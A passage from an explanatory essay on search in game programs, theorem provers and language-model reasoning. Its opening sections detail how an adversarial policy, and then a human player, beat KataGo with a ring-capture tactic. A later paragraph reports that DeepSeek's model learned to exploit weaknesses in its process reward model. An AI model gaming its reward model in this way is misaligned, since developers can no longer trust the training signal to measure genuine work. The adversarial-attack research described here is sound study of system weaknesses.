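The ring adversary also won a few games against programs it had not trained against. It beat Leela Zero, an open-source Go program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, in 8 of 132 games (6.1 percent) and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142 (3.5 percent). These rates are low, but both programs were playing at settings the researchers consider superhuman, and the adversary's search still assumed they would reply as KataGo would.

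Pelrine, who studied the adversary's games and then used its method without a computer's help, did much better. He sets up a small group for the program to surround, then surrounds the resulting ring and secures the capture before the program defends. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Mezha.Media quotes him as saying the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

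On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program available there at the time. He also captured a ring in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero when it used 4,096 visits.

Pelrine, a strong amateur who knew about the rings, then gave JBXKata005 handicaps of three, five and finally nine stones, and won each time. A professional given nine extra stones would practically never lose to anyone. The world's top player needed two extra stones to beat KataGo in a normal match.

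Other people have since used rings to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Several of these programs were trained separately, which suggests that the error comes from their common design or from self-play rather than from an accident in KataGo's training. The trained adversary probably did worse than Pelrine against Leela Zero because its tactics were fitted to KataGo's replies, while Pelrine could adjust to a different opponent.

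KataGo's developer, lightvector, had known about the misjudgement for some time. He wrote in the forum discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that he had tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and probably MiniGo when the weakness was first noticed, in about 2020 or 2021, and that all of them shared it. But Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used it to win games. Rings are rare in normal play, so a player has to build one on purpose.

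### Measuring exploitability

An Elo rating describes how a player does against the opponents it has met, while exploitability describes how it does against the opponent best able to beat it. The best response to a player is the strategy that scores highest against it. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, a player's exploitability in a game like Go is the best response's average score when it plays each side equally often. A perfect player has an exploitability of 0, and one that a suitable opponent can always beat has an exploitability of 1.

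In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is to always play paper, which wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, so the player's exploitability is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Choosing all three equally often reduces it to 0.

Calculating exploitability exactly in Go would require searching the whole game tree, but any trained opponent gives a lower bound, because the best response must do at least as well. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a 95.7 percent win rate is an average score of 0.957 − 0.043 = 0.914. The patched KataGo therefore has an exploitability of at least about 0.91 at 4,096 visits, if the adversary plays both colours equally often. A failed attack doesn't show that exploitability is low, because a better attack may exist.

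In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues at DeepMind and the University of Alberta developed a related method. Their attacker also learns against a frozen opponent and, during search, draws that opponent's replies from its policy network. They first tested it in games small enough to calculate the best possible score exactly, such as simplified poker, where it usually achieved over 95 percent of that score. They then attacked Go-playing replicas of AlphaZero that searched 800 positions per move.

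Without a curriculum, the attacker won about 20 percent of its games against the standard AlphaZero and 40 percent against a variant with a different training target for its value network. The variant was stronger, winning about 77 percent of their direct games. Timbers and colleagues concluded that choosing a program by direct games alone could mean picking the more vulnerable one. The warning is reasonable, but these figures only weakly support it. A copy of either program would win half its games against the original, so an attacker that wins 20 or 40 percent is far from a best response. The difference may only show which program was easier to learn against.

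A curriculum that raised AlphaZero's search in steps from one visit to 800 worked much better. Timbers and colleagues reported a win rate of around 90 percent, but Wang and colleagues read the same graph as showing 90 percent against AlphaZero without search and 65 percent at 800 visits.

Even the lower figure is well above half, but the strength of this AlphaZero is uncertain. It never played people or KataGo, and DeepMind has not released it. Wang and colleagues estimated that at 800 visits it was somewhere between one of the world's top 300 players and slightly superhuman, depending on which other programs they compared it with. KataGo's strength is much better established, and their ring adversary won most games against KataGo even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

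## The same design in theorem proving

KataGo typically keeps rating a doomed ring of its stones as safe until a move or so before the adversary captures it. Programs that prove theorems use the same kind of fallible guidance, but a separate program checks every finished proof exactly. A bad guess can slow the prover or make it fail, but cannot make it accept a false proof.

### A proof as a game

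The checker belongs to a proof assistant, which is software for writing proofs as computer code. The provers described here mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created at Microsoft in 2013. At each point in a proof, Lean shows the goals still to be proved and the facts available for proving them. The user then enters a tactic, a short command that settles a goal or replaces it with others. Once no goals are left, a small part of Lean called the kernel checks the logic of the whole proof.

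*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the statement that if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k. A tactic for proof by induction splits it into two goals. The first is the case k = 0, which is the assumption itself, so a second tactic settles it. The second goal is to show that if the claim holds for k, it also holds for k + 1. A third tactic applies a library theorem about adding 1 to both sides, which reduces this goal to the claim for k. That claim is already assumed, so a fourth tactic finishes the proof.

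Theorem proving can be treated as a game in which the state is the list of open goals, a move is a tactic, and the player wins when the kernel accepts the proof. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, but a tactic is a piece of text, so the number of possible tactics is unlimited. The program can try only the tactics its network generates, and if they all fail, it has no information about where to look next. A wrong tactic also often leaves an unprovable goal on which the search can waste much of its time, whereas a weak chess move need not lose the game.

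The prover's search tree has the same structure as a minimax tree, even though the prover has no opponent. The prover needs only one tactic that works, but a tactic works only if every subgoal it leaves can be proved, just as a chess move is good only if it holds up against every reply. AlphaZero can concentrate on the most likely replies, but the prover has to prove every subgoal of each tactic it uses.

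Chess programs, like theorem provers, learn the result only at the end. But every self-play game has a result, while a failed proof attempt doesn't show whether the statement is false, the approach was wrong or the time was too short. A prover also needs a large supply of statements to practise on, whereas self-play can start every game from the same position.

### HyperTree Proof Search

*Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024) describes the simpler search used by GPT-f, an early language-model prover. The model writes several proof steps for a state, and the proof assistant runs them. The program then expands the unexplored state with the highest score, which is the product of the probabilities of the steps leading to it. A state reached by three steps with a probability of 0.5 each scores 0.125, so the program would first expand a state reached by a single step with a probability of 0.2.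 Scores only fall with depth, so the search can jump between unfinished attempts without going deep into any of them.

Lample's team, mostly from Meta, replaced this with HyperTree Proof Search, which is modelled on AlphaZero. Its network writes tactics and also estimates the chance that a goal is provable. AlphaZero follows a single path on each pass, while HyperTree Proof Search picks a tactic and continues into all of its subgoals, so each pass selects a whole plan for the proof. This is practical because most tactics leave only one or two goals. The value of a plan is the product of the estimates for its open goals. A tactic that leaves two goals with estimated chances of 0.9 and 0.2 has a value of 0.18, so the search would favor one that leaves a single goal with a chance of 0.5. Multiplying the estimates assumes that the goals are independent, an assumption Lample's team made for simplicity.

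Training the network to imitate the search's visits, roughly as AlphaZero does, worked poorly here. The success rate on theorems from Metamath, a proof system whose only rule is substitution, was 51.6 percent, compared with 68.6 percent when the network learned only from the shortest proof found for each theorem. Many visits to a tactic are apparently a weak sign that it belongs in a proof.

The full system eventually proved 82.6 percent of a held-out set of Metamath theorems, compared with 56.5 percent for GPT-f. But it had practised on these statements without seeing their proofs. It proved 72.4 percent of theorems it had never seen, up from 61.2 percent for the same network before it learned from its own searches. On miniF2F, a set of school competition problems, it solved 41.0 percent in Lean, while GPT-f solved 36.6 percent.

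### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepMind's AlphaProof, which is much closer to AlphaZero in scale. Its 3-billion-parameter network reads the open goals, writes candidate tactics, and estimates how many more tactics the proof needs.

When the search reaches a new state, it samples six tactics, discards those that Lean rejects, and merges those that lead to the same state. With the published settings, it samples a second batch of six after about 2,150 visits to that state and a third after about 6,800. Even the starting state, which every simulation visits, therefore gets at most 12 different tactics in a search of 4,000 simulations. The probabilities that the network gave the sampled tactics hardly matter, because the search raises each one to the power 1/200, which turns 0.5 into 0.997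 and 0.001 into 0.966. The network influences the choice of moves mainly through which tactics it generates.

A goal estimated to need n more steps scores 0.99 to the power n − 1, so a goal ten steps from the end scores 0.91 and one fifty steps away scores 0.61. The search prefers tactics that lead to high scores. When a tactic splits a goal into several, the search works mainly on the subgoal with the lowest score, which looks hardest, because time spent on the others would be wasted if that one is impossible.

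AlphaProof counts only the longest branch of a proof. Subgoals that take 3 and 10 steps need 13 in total, as do subgoals that take 6 and 7, but AlphaProof values the first split at −10 and the second at −7. This rewards the network for dividing a problem evenly.

Hubert and colleagues compare proving to a single-player game in a perfect simulator. A chess program has to commit to each move, but AlphaProof can keep one search tree for the whole attempt and return to any part of it.

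### Training on variants of a hard problem

AlphaProof first learned from about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. A language model then translated about a million problems from ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements for practice. Many translations were wrong. Shortly before the 2024 Olympiad, the translator got 60 percent of a sample of Olympiad problems right. Mistranslated problems were still useful because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove them. During this practice, the network learned only from successful proofs and disproofs.

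For the hardest problems, AlphaProof adds a second round of training on the problem itself. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate results. A copy of the network then trains on the variants and the original problem until it proves the original or runs out of time. By proving an easier variant, it may learn a step that its search would otherwise never have tried.

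The table shows results that Hubert and colleagues report for three sets of competition problems. The Olympiad problems exclude geometry, and the Putnam problems come from a competition for undergraduates.

| Prover | Computation per problem | miniF2F | Past Olympiads | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperTree Proof Search | – | 41.0% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | – | 88.9% | – | 5.3% |
| AlphaProof, search only | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
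| AlphaProof, search only | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| AlphaProof with variants | 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| AlphaProof with variants | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof used a corrected version of miniF2F, so the figures in that column are not strictly comparable. The benefit of the variants is also hard to separate from that of the extra computation. Increasing search 360-fold, from two minutes to 12 hours, added 10.5 points on the Olympiad problems and 11.5 on the Putnam problems. If gains had continued at the same rate per tenfold increase, 500 TPU-days of plain search would have added about another 12 and 13.5 points. Training on variants added 14.6 and 16.7. Plain search may well have levelled off before 500 TPU-days, but how much better the variants are is unclear from the table.

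### The 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems for school students. In 2024 AlphaProof proved three of them, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold.

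Each of AlphaProof's three proofs took two to three days of training on variants, while contestants have nine hours for all six problems. The system's earlier training used far more compute. The main phase took about 80,000 TPU-days (for example, 4,000 chips for 20 days), and producing the translated problems took another 100,000.

Human experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean, so AlphaProof did not have to interpret their wording. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. For each of these, a language model suggested 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof tried to disprove them, searching for up to ten minutes on each. It refuted 99 percent of the wrong answers to the first problem and 98 percent for the second, but only 7 percent for the sixth.

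### Aristotle

Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, solved five of the six problems of the 2025 Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Its core, according to *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025), is a tree search like AlphaProof's, in which one large network writes the moves and evaluates the states. The search works on the most difficult subgoal first. When different tactics lead to the same state, it treats the results as one state, as a chess engine does with its transposition table. It can also try to prove the negation of a goal, which lets it abandon false goals.

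A second system plans proofs for this search. It writes a proof in ordinary language, divides it into lemmas (short intermediate results), translates them into Lean and corrects the errors Lean reports. The search then tries to prove the lemmas before the theorem. If the theorem remains unproven, the system keeps the proven lemmas, revises the others and starts again. Like AlphaProof, Aristotle can retrain its network during the attempt, using records of its own searches.

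Aristotle has since contributed to research mathematics. *Positivity and negativity for h-bases for n* (2026), a paper in number theory, credits it with finding and verifying the first proofs of some of the paper's main results. One of the mathematicians then studied these proofs and wrote new ones for publication, using some of Aristotle's methods.

### Writing the whole proof at once

Other provers use little or no tree search. A language model writes a complete proof, Lean checks it, and if it fails the model writes another or revises the first. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and ByteDance's Seed-Prover work this way. LeMagIT's *Leanstral 1.5* describes how the French company Mistral trains its prover to submit a proof, read Lean's feedback and try again until the proof passes or the budget runs out.

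Both approaches reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 Olympiad, Seed-Prover with proofs in Lean. PutnamBench, which contains 672 Putnam problems, allows a broader comparison. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) gives the benchmark's leaderboard from January 2026, which includes these results.

| System | Problems solved | Computation per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Aleph Prover | 668 | $68 on average |
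| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 581 | 10 days on one H20 processor |
| Hilbert | 462 | about 1,840 attempts |
| Seed-Prover | 329 | "medium" setting |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 | 184 attempts |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 | 1,024 attempts |

Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 86 percent of the problems. AlphaProof solved at most 56 percent, but on a subset of 189 problems and with a network from an earlier period. *LEAP* (2026) explains that Hilbert combines Goedel-Prover-V2 with a general language model. Hilbert solved more than five times as many problems as Goedel-Prover-V2 alone, though with far more attempts.

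In July 2026 Mistral reported that Leanstral 1.5, whose weights are public, had solved 587 of the benchmark's 672 problems (The Decoder, *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks*). By September, several systems were reported to have solved all of them (*Numina Fuse*, 2026), so the benchmark can no longer distinguish between the strongest provers.

### Search, guidance or checker

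The best evidence on what each part contributes comes from a small open prover. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) combines a search modelled on AlphaProof's with Reaper-1, a network of 1.7 billion parameters. The prover solved 195 of the 244 miniF2F test problems, or 79.9 percent, with 32 attempts at each.

The search contributed little at that stage. Reaper-1 solved 188 problems with 512 simulations per attempt and 195 with 16 times as many. It still solved 193 when the researchers replaced every estimate of the remaining steps with zero. Training on its own searches helped much more, raising the number of problems it solved with eight attempts each from 134 to 191.

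These tests understate the value of search, because search also found the proofs that the network learned from. When Lample and colleagues removed the value estimates from training as well, HyperTree Proof Search lost more, falling from 57.4 to 52.2 percent on unseen Metamath theorems. Even so, Kimina-Prover, a prover of the same size that writes whole proofs, solves 76.6 percent of miniF2F with 32 attempts. Reaper-1's lead of 3.3 points over Kimina-Prover also depends on a separate neural network that finds relevant library theorems. With a simpler, rule-based method in its place, Reaper-1 falls to 75.8 percent. Equal numbers of attempts do not mean equal computation, because Reaper-1 runs thousands of simulations per attempt, while Kimina-Prover writes a single proof.

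Training also made Reaper-1 behave more like a whole-proof system. On problems it could solve both before and after training, the average proof shrank from 21.7 steps to 5.2, while the median length of a step grew from 19 characters to 66, as part of the search moved inside the individual steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to aim for useful intermediate results, but they also point out that the training rewarded it for using few steps, however much work each step contained.

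Learned guidance therefore carried over from games more fully than tree search did. A prover needs a network to suggest steps because it cannot list them all, and training on successful attempts improves those suggestions whether the attempts come from tree search or from generating whole proofs. Tree search remains useful, and Aristotle combines it with planning in ordinary language, but many strong provers don't use it.

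All of these systems use an exact checker, which plays a larger role here than in chess or Go. AlphaZero also applies exact rules, but it usually has to choose moves based on its estimates. A prover submits nothing until it has a complete proof. Its estimates affect how long it takes and whether it succeeds, like the guesses about move order in alpha-beta search. The checker also provides reliable training examples without a human judge.

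However, the checker can only confirm that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof passed Lean and checkers built by others, but mathematicians are debating whether it answers the original question (Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*).

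Very long proofs may be checkable only by machine. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organization that develops Lean ran the proof through the checker and expressed "full confidence" in it. The checker's kernel could contain a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

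## Whether tree search carries over to language-model reasoning

Theorem provers could borrow AlphaZero's search because Lean defines their positions and moves and checks the result. Language models do most of their reasoning in ordinary text, where no program does this. A language model resembles a policy network playing without search. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), adds one token, and repeats. Models often do better when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer.

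### Positions, moves and evaluations in text

In language-model reasoning, the obvious counterpart of a game position is the text written so far. But the same point in a solution can be worded in many ways, so a program cannot easily recognize when it has reached that point before, as a chess engine can with its transposition table. The text can also contain a mistake, with no equivalent of the rules of chess to show that the position is illegal.

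A move could be a token, a sentence, an equation or a paragraph. If it is a token, a solution of 1,000 tokens becomes a game of 1,000 plies with thousands of options at each. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) suggests making each move small enough for the model to produce varied candidates and large enough for it to judge their prospects. The advice is sensible, but the programmer still has to decide where moves begin and end for each kind of task.

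Evaluation is the hardest part of tree search to define for language-model reasoning. The rules of chess fix the true value of each position. The value of a half-finished solution could be the chance that the model will complete it correctly, but that depends on the model and on how much more it may write. Scoring the finished text also requires knowing the right answer. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, calls mathematics an ideal testbed for MCTS because its problems have clear, verifiable solutions. Even in mathematics, a correct final answer does not prove that each step was correct, since two errors can cancel.

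### Tree of Thoughts

Yao and colleagues wanted to give language models the kind of search that Newell, Shaw and Simon had described in the 1950s, in which a problem solver uses heuristics to explore a tree of partial solutions. One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four numbers with basic arithmetic. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

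Each equation was one step. OpenAI's GPT-4 proposed candidates for the next equation and rated each one as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program collected three ratings per candidate, kept the five best candidates and moved on to the next step. GPT-4 thus served as both the policy network and the value network without extra training.

| Method | Success on 100 fairly hard games |
|---|---|
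| One chain of thought | 4% |
| Most common answer among 100 chains | 9% |
| At least one of 100 chains correct | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one candidate per step | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five candidates per step | 74% |

About 60 percent of the single chains had already failed after the first equation, which explains why a chance to reconsider helped so much. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) counts about 280 model calls per game for the search, four for each of about 70 positions, compared with 100 for the hundred separate chains.

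The Game of 24 also has exact positions and moves. The position is the set of remaining numbers, and a move combines two of them. There are at most 36 moves at the first step, 18 at the second and six at the last, which makes at most 3,888 lines of play. The experiment showed that GPT-4 could guide a search, but this search hardly needed guidance, because an ordinary program could try every line in an instant.

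### rStar-Math

rStar-Math (2025) applied MCTS to school mathematics with a small model of 7 billion parameters. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), each step consists of an explanation and a piece of Python code, and the system runs the code to check the step. A second model scores the steps. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) calls it a process preference model, because it judges the quality of individual steps and not just final answers.

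The training resembled AlphaZero's. The search produced solutions to 747,000 problems, both models learned from those solutions, and the search ran again with the improved models. After four rounds, rStar-Math solved 90.0 percent of problems on MATH, a standard benchmark, more than OpenAI's much larger o1-preview. It solved 53.3 percent of problems on the AIME, a competition for strong American school students.

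Running code makes a reasoning step easier to check, but it only confirms that the code executes. A program that adds two probabilities when it should multiply them still runs without an error. The 90 percent figure also combines the effects of better training data and search at answer time, so it does not show how much the finished model depended on tree search.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on the tree

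The Chinese company DeepSeek tried a similar loop on a larger scale and abandoned it. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the company prompted a model to divide its answers into marked steps and ran MCTS over them, guided by a value model. It then trained both models on the solutions the search found and repeated the process.

They give two reasons for the failure. Text offers exponentially more continuations than chess, so they limited the number from each position, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. They also found it hard to train a value model that could judge unfinished answers precisely. Since the value model guides every step of the search, its errors limited what could be learned in the next round.

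Guo and colleagues also list process reward models, which score each step of a solution, among their unsuccessful attempts. They had difficulty defining a step and judging whether an intermediate step was correct. The language model also learned to exploit weaknesses in the scoring model, much as the ring adversary exploited KataGo's network.

DeepSeek gave no figures for these attempts and cautioned that the failures do not prove the methods unworkable. It also accepted that MCTS can improve answers when a good value model already exists. AlphaProof made a loop of this kind work, but it had Lean to reject invalid steps and confirm complete proofs. rStar-Math used Python code as a partial substitute for Lean. DeepSeek's account fits this pattern, since it was trying to search text that no program could check until the final answer.

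### Training on final answers

DeepSeek judged the reasoning only by its final answer. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by having the model write 16 solutions to each question and checking the answers with fixed rules, such as comparing a number with the known result or running a program on test cases. Another reward covered only the format.

The training method compares each solution with the others for the same question:

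A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

where r is the solution's reward. If four of 16 solutions are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct solution gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the correct ones more probable. The group's average shows how hard the question is for the model, so the method needs no value network.

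During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its solutions grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being programmed to. The final version, DeepSeek-R1, also learned from other kinds of examples and reached 79.8 percent.

### Is a long chain a search?

Such a chain is arguably a learned search. The model proposes an approach, examines it, drops it and tries another, all in one text. It also varies its effort, as a search program does when it spends more time on difficult positions. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens for easy problems and over 18,000 for the hardest. It averaged 8,793 tokens and solved 61.8 percent of the problems.

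Guo and colleagues compared R1 with GPT-4o, which rarely backtracks and solved 24.7 percent of the problems with 711 tokens per answer. Taking the most common of 16 GPT-4o answers hardly improved the result, though it used more tokens in total than one R1 chain. Within a single chain, a model can use what it found in a failed approach, which separate attempts do not allow. But the two models also differ in training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of backtracking.

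Other results count against the view that the chain is an effective search. R1 sometimes gets trapped in a wrong line of reasoning. When Guo and colleagues sampled 64 chains per AIME problem, at least one was correct for 90.0 percent of the problems, compared with 79.8 percent for a single chain. A search that reliably returned to neglected alternatives would gain less from starting over. MCTS uses visit counts to return to them, but a chain of text contains no such record unless the model writes one, and nothing forces the model to go back.

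The wording of a chain of thought is also weak evidence of what the model is doing. Guo and colleagues report a sudden increase in the word "wait" during training and print an example in which the model interrupts itself with an "aha moment". But the model then goes back to the start and squares both sides of the equation, as it did the first time, which may be a useful check but is not a new branch.

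The model may also have picked up some of these habits before the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek acknowledges that its base model's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. To test whether its method depended on such answers, DeepSeek applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model released before the first reasoning models. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 7.9 percent for the ordinary version of that model to 22.3 percent. The method therefore works without them, though the accuracy figures do not show whether backtracking caused the gain.

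### Language models that play board games

Board games allow a cleaner test because their rules define every position. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model entirely on game data written as text. Given a position, the model lists legal moves with an estimated winning chance for each, then names the best move. For chess, the estimates are based on Stockfish's evaluations.

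They then added search in two ways. In external search, a separate program runs MCTS and the language model supplies the evaluations. The model also writes the position after each move, so the search, like MuZero's, needs no rules engine. If the model's output doesn't fit the required format, the program gives that branch a value of minus infinity so that the search avoids it.

| Chess player | Estimated Elo |
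|---|---|
| Language model without search | 2923 |
| With 100 simulations | 2988 |
| With 500 simulations | 3131 |
| With 2,000 simulations | 3209 |
| Stockfish at full strength, 2 seconds per move | 3474 |

From 100 to 2,000 simulations, the model gained about 51 points per doubling, a little less than the 60 to 80 points in the earlier comparisons of chess programs. The absolute ratings are less reliable. Ruoss and colleagues' network is rated 2926 on this scale, but it was rated 2299 in their own tournament. Schultz and colleagues also note that their searching players are too slow for the blitz games that anchor the scale.

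A language model trained for internal search writes the whole search tree as text before choosing a move, without using an outside program. In one example, the model first ranked a move to d6 highest, but searching its top three moves one step further showed that only a capture on g6 won. The model played better when it wrote larger trees, which took more text. The tree had the requested shape in 99.6 percent of 5,980 positions.

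The result from Schultz and colleagues shows that a language model can search within one chain of text, but not that R1 does. They trained their model on well-formed trees with Stockfish's evaluations, while DeepSeek rewarded only the answer. Schultz and colleagues also say that designing good value functions for general conversation remains an open question.

*Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes LoGos, a general language model trained to discuss a Go position in ordinary language and then name a move. LoGos runs no tree search during play, but KataGo used search to label the 10 million positions LoGos trained on, and the training text included the variations KataGo found. Reinforcement learning then rewarded moves according to KataGo's ranking.

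The 7-billion-parameter version of LoGos chose one of KataGo's candidate moves in 88.1 percent of 1,000 test positions, while three general models from 2025 or earlier did so in 17.6 to 34.3 percent. The test is lenient, because KataGo lists up to ten candidates per position. Ma and colleagues claim that LoGos plays at a level comparable to professionals, but its opponents in their reported games were other programs, some trained to imitate humans. LoGos therefore shows that a model can learn to reproduce the results of a search in its text, much as Ruoss and colleagues' network learned search results in chess. It does not show that the model could have discovered those moves without KataGo.

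### Choosing among many answers

The simplest way to spend more computation on a question is to sample many answers and pick one. This avoids evaluating unfinished text, but a person or program still has to judge the finished answers.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30 percent of the time and its attempts are independent. A perfect judge finds a correct answer whenever there is one. A second judge labels each answer "right" or "wrong" and errs 10 percent of the time in either direction. The program picks at random among the answers this judge accepts, or among all the answers if it accepts none. A third judge ranks the answers by score and puts correct ones above nearly all wrong ones, but one wrong answer in 100 contains a subtle flaw that earns it the highest score of all.

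| Answers sampled | Perfect judge | Judge with 10% errors | Judge that 1% of wrong answers fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 65% | 74% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 79% | 89% |
| 64 | nearly 100% | 79% | 64% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 79% | 17% |

Out of every 100 answers, the second judge accepts 27 correct ones (0.9 × 30) and seven wrong ones (0.1 × 70). Only 27 of every 34 accepted answers are right, so success can't exceed 79 percent however many answers the model produces. The third judge works well with 16 answers, but a sample of 256 will usually contain a wrong answer that it rates highly. Picking the highest of many unreliable scores causes the same problem in game-tree pathology.

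The cap falls quickly as questions get harder. If 2 percent of the answers are correct, the second judge accepts 1.8 correct answers and 9.8 wrong ones per 100, so success cannot exceed 16 percent. A perfect judge would reach 87 percent with 100 samples. Drawing more samples would not raise the second judge's cap, but cutting the rate at which it accepts wrong answers from 10 percent to 1 percent would raise the cap to 65 percent.

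A majority vote needs no judge but works only if the right answer is the most common one. For R1 on the AIME, voting among 64 chains raised accuracy from 79.8 to 86.7 percent. That is 26 of 30 problems, and a perfect judge would have reached 27. Voting is easy on competition problems because their answers are single numbers, but research proofs are much harder to compare. The Sociable reported that models including GPT-5.2 Pro had confidently given proofs for all ten problems in First Proof, a test of research mathematics, but that only two held up under expert review.

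### What laboratories disclosed in 2026

OpenAI's *first proof submissions* states that for some First Proof problems the company presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgement. Its staff also sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising. In August, OpenAI published proofs for ten problems by a pre-release version of its model Astra and put the cost at under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

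The largest release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company says a single agent produced almost all the results from a single prompt. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists exceptions to the standard procedure, including the result on the Riemann zeta function.

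This makes it unlikely that OpenAI produced most of the results with a large team of agents or an outside program that ran a tree search. But its announcement does not say whether ChatGPT Pro itself runs several chains in parallel and chooses among them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens, enough for about 100 to 2,000 chains of R1's average length or one extremely long chain.

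Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, citing Scientific American, says OpenAI did not publish the prompts, so the two accounts conflict. Even a full summary might leave out failed parallel attempts.

OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published results for roughly 9 percent of them. Its announcement does not explain how the company separated good proofs from bad ones. Lean had checked about 42 percent of the main results, and the model, a person or both judged the rest. On 7 October, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

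## Do these programs fit Simon's account of bounded rationality?

Simon and Schaeffer argued in 1992 that every feasible way of playing chess yields satisfactory rather than optimal moves. Programs have since become far stronger than any human, but their play has not refuted this. Stockfish has misjudged a fortress after searching billions of positions, and KataGo has chosen a losing move after 25,600 visits in an endgame that a solver can work out exactly.

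The exceptions are games and positions small enough to solve. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), a study of human mistakes in chess, makes the same distinction between engines, whose moves rarely come with a guarantee, and tablebases. Simon and Schaeffer's claim therefore holds for full-size chess and Go. The claim is modest, because it is as true of a beginner as of Stockfish, and it leaves open whether the programs choose moves the way Simon described.

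### A standard or a budget

AlphaZero searches until it reaches its limit on node visits or time. A satisficer would stop at the first option that met its standard, but AlphaZero has no such standard.

The earlier three-move example shows the difference between satisficing and AlphaZero's search. A satisficer with a standard of +0.25 would reject A, whose first evaluation is +0.2, and play B, which returns +0.3. Extra time would not change its choice. With a budget of 40 visits, AlphaZero also plays B, but only because the budget runs out. With 57 visits, it finds that C is better. Programs get stronger with each doubling of computation because they keep searching after they have found a good move.

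Simon allowed the standard for what is good enough to change with experience. But a player who keeps raising that standard to the best value found so far, and stops only when time runs out, is choosing the best move found in the time available. If that counts as satisficing, the term no longer describes a particular method.

Some parts of these systems satisfice in the strict sense. An alpha-beta engine stops trying moves in a position once one of them reaches beta, and a theorem prover stops at the first proof that the checker accepts. In both cases a better option would add nothing, so stopping early is also optimal.

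### How people choose among winning moves

Human chess players seem to fit Simon's description better. Salant and Spenkuch (2024), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, devised a test that separates satisficers from maximizers, who compare several moves and take the one that looks best. Both kinds of player misjudge complex moves more often than simple ones.

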